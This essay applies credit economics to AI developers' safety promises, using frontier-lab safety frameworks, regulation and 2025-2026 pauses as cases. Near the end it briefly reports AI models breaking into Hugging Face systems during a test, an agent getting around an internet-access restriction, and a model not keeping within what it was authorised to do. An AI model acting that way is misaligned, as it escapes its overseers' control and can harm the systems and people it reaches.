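Permanent exclusion is the strongest threat lenders can make with future credit, but it also makes them lose good customers. If bad luck causes a default on one loan in twenty, permanent exclusion removes 40% of even the most committed borrowers within ten loans.

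Temporary exclusion of defaulters is hard to sustain. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, studied large societies in which strangers deal with each other and records last for a limited time. Lenders in these societies have a reason to lend to a defaulter whose exclusion is nearly over, and such exceptions can cause the whole system of exclusion to break down.

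Suppose that a default shuts a borrower out for three rounds, that each round of credit is worth 40 to her with no discounting, and that she can keep 100 by defaulting. A borrower with a clean record would lose 120 in future credit if she defaulted, so she repays. Now consider a defaulter in her last round of exclusion. If someone lends to her and she defaults again, she too will lose three rounds, so she is as safe as a borrower with a clean record. A lender who can see the date of her default will therefore lend to her. But if every lender does this, exclusion lasts only two rounds and costs 80. Since this is less than the 100 a borrower can keep by defaulting, borrowers no longer repay and lenders stop lending.

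Vaguer records solve the problem. Suppose lenders can see only that a borrower defaulted at some point in the last three rounds. A borrower who has just defaulted would lose only one extra round, worth 40, by defaulting again, and one in the middle round would lose two, worth 80. Both would keep the 100 rather than repay. Lenders can't tell them from a borrower in her last round, so they refuse all of them, and exclusion lasts the full three rounds. Bhaskar and Thomas found that coarse records can sustain trust where exact ones can't, because they create adverse selection among the defaulters. However, lenders also turn away some people who would have repaid.

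In *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues (2022) planned a trial to find out whether people who default on digital loans can't repay or won't. They worked with a lender in southern Africa and chose borrowers whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. Everyone in the trial received weekly text reminders and a new due date four weeks away. One group could repay in four weekly installments, another learned that repaying would make them eligible for a new loan, and a third got both offers. A comparison group got only the reminders and the new due date.

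The installment plan worked better than the promise of new credit. It raised the share of borrowers who paid anything from 16% to 25% and made borrowers 41% more likely to clear the debt during the program. Telling borrowers that they could borrow again had no effect on average, and adding this message to the plan didn't improve the results. Burlando and colleagues also found that overdue borrowers whom nobody contacted repaid much less. The reminders that went with the plan accounted for up to 69% of its total effect on clearing debts.

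The results suggest that borrowers were unable to pay, or at least disorganised, since the plan didn't reduce what anyone owed, but they don't rule out strategic default. Borrowers who had ignored a debt for three months may have cared little about future loans from this lender. And 41% didn't believe that late payment would exclude them for good, so they may have learned nothing new from the message.

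About 80% of the defaulters who cleared their debts took another loan from the same lender. Borrowers in the installment plan group repaid around 80% of these new loans, close to the repayment rate of first-time borrowers in Carlson's study, although the lenders and periods differ. However, most defaulters had not cleared their debts. The notices about eligibility may also have made borrowers more stressed and less financially secure, perhaps by reminding them of the credit they had lost.

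The main danger is that borrowers who expect readmission have less reason to pay on time. The trial can't show how large this effect is, because its borrowers had taken out their loans and fallen behind while the lender still threatened to exclude late payers permanently. The lender had just dropped that policy, but it had told only the borrowers who received the eligibility notices, and 59% of respondents still expected permanent exclusion at the start.

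## How far an AI developer's safety promises resemble a debt

A loan is a contract, so a lender can add a covenant to it, take collateral or report a default to a credit bureau. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have made many of their safety promises without any contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have each published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the provisions as if-then commitments, meaning that the developer takes a specified step if a model reaches a specified capability level. Amazon's framework, for example, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

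Suppose a developer promises not to sell a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. The promise is easy to keep while the developer's models fall well short of that ability. By the time a model reaches it, the developer may have spent billions on that model, and customers may be waiting. People will already have trusted the developer, much as a lender hands over money before knowing whether the borrower will repay it.

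Economists have mostly modelled AI developers as competitors in a race rather than as borrowers, so applying the repayment condition to them is an inference.

### Who lends, and what they lend

| In lending | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Lender | regulators, customers, staff and the public |
| Loan | freedom to build and sell stronger models, largely on the developer's own terms |
| Amount due | the cost of keeping a promise, such as profit lost by delaying a model |
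| Repayment | keeping the promise when it is costly |
| Strategic default | breaking a promise the developer could have kept |
| Continuation value | what future trust is worth to the developer |
| Outside option | what the developer still has after losing that trust |

Different groups trust an AI developer in different ways. Regulators may let it supervise itself, customers build products on its models, and engineers who could work elsewhere choose to work there. The public bears part of the risk, usually without being asked.

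Default through inability is rarer here than in lending, because a developer can nearly always hold a model back. Inability would be clearer if a company promised to protect a model from thieves, spent what it reasonably could on security and lost the model anyway. A company that would go bankrupt if it delayed a release falls somewhere between inability and strategic default.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor can't abandon, or can't abandon without significant loss. By that definition, publishing a safety framework doesn't commit a developer unless breaking it would cause the developer a significant loss. The repayment condition is met only if that loss is large enough to deter the developer from breaking the framework.

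### What growth does to the comparison

As a developer grows, it has more to gain from breaking a promise, because each month of delay from keeping it costs more revenue. It also has more to lose, because more revenue depends on people trusting it. These effects lead to opposite predictions about whether growth makes a developer more reliable.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and keeping a promise would delay a model and cost it a quarter of one year's revenue. If it breaks the promise, some customers leave, and it loses 4% of its revenue every year from next year on. It values a dollar received a year from now at 90 cents today, so the total loss is worth nine times the yearly loss. For simplicity, the example treats revenue as profit. The "trust at stake" in the table is the continuation value minus the outside option.

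| Situation | Yearly revenue | Cost of keeping the promise | Trust at stake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | keeps it |
| Six times larger, nothing else changed | 60 | 15 | 21.6 | keeps it |
| Also, rivals are closer and delay costs 40% | 60 | 24 | 21.6 | breaks it |
| Delay costs 25%, but only 2% of revenue would leave | 60 | 15 | 10.8 | breaks it |
| Delay costs 40%, but 8% of revenue would leave | 60 | 24 | 43.2 | keeps it |

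Growth alone doesn't change how reliable a developer is, because both amounts become six times larger and the ratio between them stays the same. A developer becomes less reliable if competition makes delay more expensive, or if its customers come to depend on it so much that they would stay whatever it did. It becomes more reliable if it sells more to customers who would leave, such as hospitals or banks that have to justify their choice of supplier. The developer may have the same clean record in all five rows, so a clean record isn't enough to tell how reliable it is.

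Expected growth, as distinct from past growth, gives a developer more reason to keep its promises. If the developer in the first row expected its revenue to rise by 5% a year, the trust at stake would be worth 6.9 instead of 3.6, so it would keep a promise that cost 5. Once it expected no further growth, it would break that promise. The trader on the loan ladder behaved the same way. A company may therefore be more careful while it is growing rapidly than it is a few years later.

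The prospect of a decisive lead could have the opposite effect. A developer might believe that its next model would put it so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's trust. It would then be like Diamond's firms in their last period, which have a long record but no future credit to protect.

### Where the likeness fails

A borrower can't reduce its debt by rewriting the contract. Even in Bulow and Rogoff's model, where debtors bargain, the lender has to agree to take less. A developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it alone, a weakness that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies in voluntary commitments generally. Some revisions are sensible, because a safeguard designed two years earlier may turn out to be useless. But a developer that finds a promise too burdensome can also withdraw it shortly before it falls due, without technically breaking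 it. An outsider would have to judge whether the new terms are an improvement or are only easier to meet.

One developer's conduct can also affect whether others keep their promises, while one household's credit card default usually doesn't change what its neighbours owe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, market incentives push the others to follow. In the example, a rival's decision to skip a safeguard could raise the cost of delay from 25% to 40%.

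The threat of exclusion is also weaker. Diamond's lenders refused defaulters out of self-interest, but an AI developer's customers may have no such reason to leave. The model can work just as well after the developer has broken a promise, and any harm may fall mostly on other people. Even customers who disapprove have a reason to keep buying. Staff can resign, but the developer can replace them. People who don't use its products share the risk but have no purchases to withhold.

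A missed payment is usually obvious, whereas people can argue for months over whether a developer has broken a safety promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Whether a developer has kept its word then depends on how much doubt its framework allows and how thoroughly it has tested. This uncertainty reduces the trust a developer can expect to lose by breaking a promise. If outsiders recognise only half of all breaches, the average loss for the developer in the first row falls from 3.6 to 1.8. That is less than the 2.5 it would give up by keeping the promise, so it breaks the promise.

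Lenders investigate borrowers because their own money is at risk, but commentators who investigate AI developers need some other reward. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a game in which commentators can investigate developers or the regulators who oversee them, and gain reputation when they give users correct advice on safety.

### When there is no next period

If a broken safety promise led to a large enough catastrophe, there might be no later period in which to punish the developer, and no punishment would help the victims. A society can't accept such a catastrophe the way lenders can accept some defaults as a cost of doing business, as the African digital lender did.

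A developer may still hold back because the catastrophe would ruin it too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined when this threat would be enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits.

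In the model, two firms that start level with safety both earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if

yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × growth of profits,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' full speed, and growth means the yearly growth of each firm's profits when both race. (This is the simplest version, with the same risk however far ahead of safety the firms are.) If safety advances half as fast as the firms can and racing makes profits grow by 10% a year, the risk has to be at least 5% a year. At 4%, both firms would earn more by racing, although the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 33%.

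Above that level, Fudenberg and Koh found a middle range of risk in which either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is higher still, only restraint can persist. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint. The firms in the model consider only their own lost profits, so it shows how far self-interest would restrain them, not how much restraint would be best for everyone else. If they also cared about the wider losses, they would hold back more easily.

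Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Fines and audits

Governments have started to provide some of the enforcement that reputation does not. The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. The terms of the American state rules are based on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

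| Rules | Start | Largest fine | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | regulator can test models itself |
| California | January 2026 | $1 million | no audit required |
| New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | no audit required |
| Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | yearly independent audit |
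| White House accord | signed September 2026 | none | auditor hired by the company |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address specific dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

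The fine rises with the developer's size, but it may still be too small. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the developer gains $15 billion − $10.8 billion = $4.2 billion by breaking its promise. A fine of 3% of its revenue would take back $1.8 billion of that. Losing a market that brings in a fifth of its revenue would cost it $12 billion in the first year alone, so the power to shut the developer out of a market is a much better deterrent than the fine.

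These powers deter only if developers expect the EU to use them. The microfinance institution in Pakistan also had a strict rule, but it did little good without enforcement. In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which asked about safety, security and independent evaluation, among other things. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are a preliminary step. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to impose penalties where appropriate, arguing that the system's credibility depended on it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also described pressure in the other direction. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that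 the EU would pay "a very big price".

American state fines are tiny by comparison. The largest fine under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is $3 million, which is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $60 billion. The Act covers risks of more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, over 300 times that fine. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

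The Illinois law may do more by making breaches visible, as a credit bureau does, than by punishing them. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish a framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each year it must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary. If audits meant that outsiders recognised nearly every breach instead of half of them, the trust at stake in the first row would rise back from 1.8 to almost 3.6, and the developer would keep its promise.

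However, the developer still sets its own thresholds. It also chooses and pays its auditor, although the payment can't depend on the findings. It can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor can therefore find that a developer has complied with terms that were too weak. Making a framework legally binding may also encourage developers to promise less in it.

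People harmed by an AI system might be able to sue for compensation in any case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law. This gives developers another reason to keep their promises, but the claim comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

### Why a developer might want to be bound

Eaton and colleagues pointed out that a harsher penalty for default can help a borrower at its credit limit, and AI developers may be in the same position. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each would invest more in safety if it could rely on the other to do so. In some cases, legal minimum safety standards give them that assurance, and both earn more while the product becomes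 safer.

Weak rules can make a product less safe than it would be without regulation. If the law sets a low minimum only for the company that adapts the system, the company that builds it may cut its own investment in safety and leave the other to meet the standard. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to check which companies a law covers when developers support it. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

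Federal rules could still replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also bring the frontier safety laws of all three states under federal law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her changes would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

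### Promises to keep promises

For now, the federal government relies on a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to put internal controls on their models, form a team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that the president called the arrangement corporate "self-policing". The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

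In December the companies added deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Deadlines make the accord a little more like a debt, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, though it is much harder to see whether the auditor has been thorough.

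Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This pledge comes closest to the monitoring bank in Diamond's model. If the evaluators could see models before release and report what they found, they would reduce the secrecy that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Diamond's bank could refuse the loan, while evaluators who find a problem can stop a release only if the developer has given them that power. A developer that gave them the power voluntarily may be able to take it back.

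## What AI developers did as their promises became costlier

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, withholding a model would have cost them little. Their revenue has since grown enormously, and both have had to decide whether to stop training or selling a model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $0.39 billion (company filing) | $6 billion, annualised (finance chief) |
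| 2025 revenue | $4.59 billion (company filing) | over $20 billion, annualised (finance chief) |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion (company) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Valuation sought in November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic's yearly figures come from the papers it filed for its stock-market listing, as summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Sherwood News took those for 2024 and 2025 from the company's finance chief, and they are annualised, meaning they extend the current pace of sales over twelve months. The last two rows rely on The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic's revenue includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

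Anthropic took in about $3.4 million a month in 2023 and about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a model for a month costs a tenth of that month's revenue, that cost has risen from about $340,000 to about $570 million.

Anthropic and OpenAI can both raise large sums. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while OpenAI has completed the first $11 billion of its latest round. But both companies have bills that a delay would not reduce. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computing power. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, while Anthropic's was $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI therefore depends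 more on investors staying confident than Anthropic does.

Rivals are close behind. On an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic models shared first place on 7 September 2026, and a newer Anthropic model led alone by the end of the month. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best score rises about 3.5 points while a developer holds a model back for three months.

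Growth alone wouldn't make either company less reliable, because a larger company also has more trust to lose. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Customers that large can ask hard questions after a scandal, but when a rival's model is nearly as good, they can also leave over a delay.

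### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for models with more dangerous abilities. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

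When Anthropic made the pledge, it had to give up almost nothing to keep it. The company's models could do little more than chat, and its revenue that year was $41 million. It had also left the highest levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined, so nobody knew how much keeping the promise would eventually require, as if a borrower had signed for a debt without knowing the amount.

The first substantial commitment came due in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced the policy's third version, the company said it had done this at reasonable cost and had applied safeguards as a precaution where it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Also in May 2025, however, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated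 insiders working for a state, but Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, arguing that theft by such people added little to the risks at this level.

The next levels looked far harder to meet. As an indication of the difficulty, Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expected it to require government help.

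On 24 February 2026, before its models had reached those levels, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will hold that model back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make such a case for their own models, Anthropic will delay until its case is at least as strong. It does not promise to delay if the race is close and even one competitor can't make such a case.

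Anthropic has therefore retained its promise to pause in the cases where pausing would hurt it least. A developer with a clear lead loses few customers by waiting, and a developer whose rivals are equally careful gives up little by matching them. Anthropic argues that a pause also does the most good in these cases, because if it stopped alone in a close race, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

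Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this argument some support, since a firm's restraint in it can depend on what the firm expects its rival to do. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules by the time the expensive levels arrived. Some copied the early ones, but Anthropic said that federal action had been slow and that its own tests were too ambiguous to persuade others. For instance, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and by the time a longer laboratory trial produced results, more powerful models were available. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

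By the definitions used for loans, this was closer to a restructuring than a default, since Anthropic changed the terms before the promise came due. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Unlike a debtor, though, Anthropic needed only the approval of its own board, in consultation with the independent trust that elects most of the board's members.

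The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered Anthropic's commitments broken, and that some now thought such promises worthless from any developer. Others pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision. Some critics replied that Anthropic employees had told them it was binding. If people joined or supported the company for that reason, the company had already gained the trust that the pledge was meant to earn.

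GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Anthropic also added promises, including a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These are useful to outsiders, but they are much easier to keep than a promise to pause, and Anthropic described the goals as "not hard commitments". By July, the policy was at version 3.4.

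### OpenAI's promise to stop at Critical

OpenAI's most demanding promise concerned the highest level of risk, which it called Critical. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would not develop a model further unless safeguards kept the model's risk at High, the level below. In the framework's example, staff forecast that a model in training will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards are in place. OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort" that it might need.

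The promise was easy to keep because no model was close to the threshold. As late as April 2025, OpenAI believed that its best models, even without safeguards, could not cause severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. That month, its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed several terms.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or devises new kinds of attack by itself | many well-defended critical systems are enough, or the same ability to devise attacks |
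| Development at Critical | only if safeguards bring the risk down to High | halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Release | only if the remaining risk is Medium or lower | only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Mass persuasion | tracked as a risk | handled under other policies |

The new cybersecurity threshold was stricter in one respect, because a model would now count as Critical if it could break into many well-defended systems, even if it could not break into all software. The test for release became harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, described the new version as clearer but not "much of a commitment", since it did not specify what level of assurance safeguards had to meet.

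Fortune (2025) reported that critics also objected to a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm the facts and announce the change first, to make it only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are demanding, but the clause makes OpenAI's promise depend on the conduct of its least careful competitor, much as Anthropic's promise now depends on its rivals.

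The time to keep the promise came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It was already dealing with a July incident in which its other models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test.

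Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. The pause covered the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so work that had cost $100 now cost roughly $120. Two weeks of OpenAI's revenue came to about $1.5 billion at its third-quarter pace, compared with $230 million at its 2024 pace. Only part of the $1.5 billion was at risk, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models.

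On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

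By its own account, OpenAI kept the promise as revised. It delayed a valuable model, spent heavily on safeguards and accepted a product that would annoy some customers. But the company both set the standard and judged whether it had met it. Some training of Astra continued under stricter controls after 7 August, while OpenAI was still assessing the model. This was allowed only if OpenAI had by then "specified" adequate safeguards, which outsiders cannot easily check.

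OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, when Astra may have crossed that threshold, OpenAI still described an update as a future step.

### The cheaper promise to publish

Developers have also promised to tell the public what they find when they test a model. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". Keeping this promise is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, since a careful developer runs the tests anyway and only has to write them up. It becomes a large sacrifice when the report isn't ready on the day a company wants to launch.

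Several developers then released models without publishing a safety report at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That week, it also revised its framework and promised to publish test results for "major deployments", which leaves it to decide what counts as major. xAI, which had not signed the 2023 promise, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. Anthropic generally published its reports at launch.

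These lapses saved little money and perhaps a few weeks of work or delay. But developers did face competitive pressure. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the broadest audit of the White House promises. They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This is one of the most expensive promises to keep, so the result fits the idea that companies neglect what costs most. But a company with good security could also score low because it keeps the details from potential thieves.

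Publishing has since become less of a choice. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, which includes a section on model reporting. A report that the law requires gives little evidence about what a company would publish voluntarily.

### Pauses that nobody had scheduled

In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. This was some of the most burdensome restraint of the year, and no promise clearly required it. The company had withdrawn its general pledge to pause six months earlier.

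In late September, OpenAI paused work with tools, including training and testing, on its most capable models after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

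Shelving a flagship model is probably the costliest of these decisions, although nobody outside OpenAI can say what it cost. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If the shortfall was in revenue, it came to about $3 billion for the quarter. The missing model may explain some of it, but so may competition from Anthropic or overly optimistic projections. OpenAI still released a cheaper model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

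### Why the companies held back

The simplest explanation for these pauses is technical need. Nearly all of them followed a security incident or a failed test, and a company can't safely run experiments on systems that its own models might break out of. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time and let each resume once it met the new rules, which looks like fixing a technical fault. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for businesses that want to leave it working unattended. If this explanation is right, OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had never published a framework.

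Technical need explains less well why OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity functions, since some customers would have paid for them. OpenAI may have feared liability. Anthropic's listing papers suggest how large such risks look to a developer. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) adds that the company was unsure whether its contracts' limits on liability would hold up. However, lawyers fill such papers with every risk they can think of, partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings show that Anthropic had considered liability but not that liability caused it to pause.

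Public pressure probably affected the timing. Before July, a developer could expect outsiders to miss many weaknesses in its research systems. After the Hugging Face incident, journalists, politicians and customers were watching. For a few months after an incident, until attention moves elsewhere, this scrutiny can expose breaches as well as a good audit would.

Principle is the hardest motive to test because it would show most clearly in decisions that outsiders never hear about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models in September, shortly before investors were due to value the company. That could have lowered its valuation, although calling for everyone to slow down hurts a company less than slowing down alone. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on important matters after the listing, which would let them accept a loss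 for the sake of safety, but also drop a promise over other shareholders' objections.

These motives can all operate at once. The sequence of events suggests that technical need was the main cause of the training pauses and that public attention made them longer or more visible. If so, the pauses reveal little about what either company would do with a dangerous model that worked well and sold well. The evidence does not show whether the limits on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came from concern for other people or concern about the developer's own losses.

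### Did the cheap promises predict anything?

Anthropic published reports at launch more consistently than OpenAI, but it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI skipped a report in 2025, then delayed one valuable model in 2026 and shelved another. Anthropic therefore appears to have done better on the promise that was easier to keep and worse on the harder one, though the ranking depends on the measure, since OpenAI scored highest in Wang and colleagues' audit. Anthropic also paused some of its training after withdrawing the pledge, and OpenAI had the more serious incident to recover from.

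Keeping the promises that were easy to keep could hardly have predicted much in any case, because most developers keep them most of the time. This is close to pooling, in which trustworthy and untrustworthy developers behave alike. If 95% of trustworthy developers and 90% of untrustworthy ones publish each report on time, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is trustworthy would be only 63% confident after ten punctual reports. A single late report after those ten would lower that to 46%.

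Google and xAI were late with reports, but neither has had to make an expensive decision as publicly as Anthropic and OpenAI have, so only two companies can be compared. Even if predictions based on their records on reports had been right for both, two guesses at even odds would both be right one time in four. With five companies, it would be one time in 32. The two cases are also not independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and paused within weeks of each other, under the same government and similar public attention.
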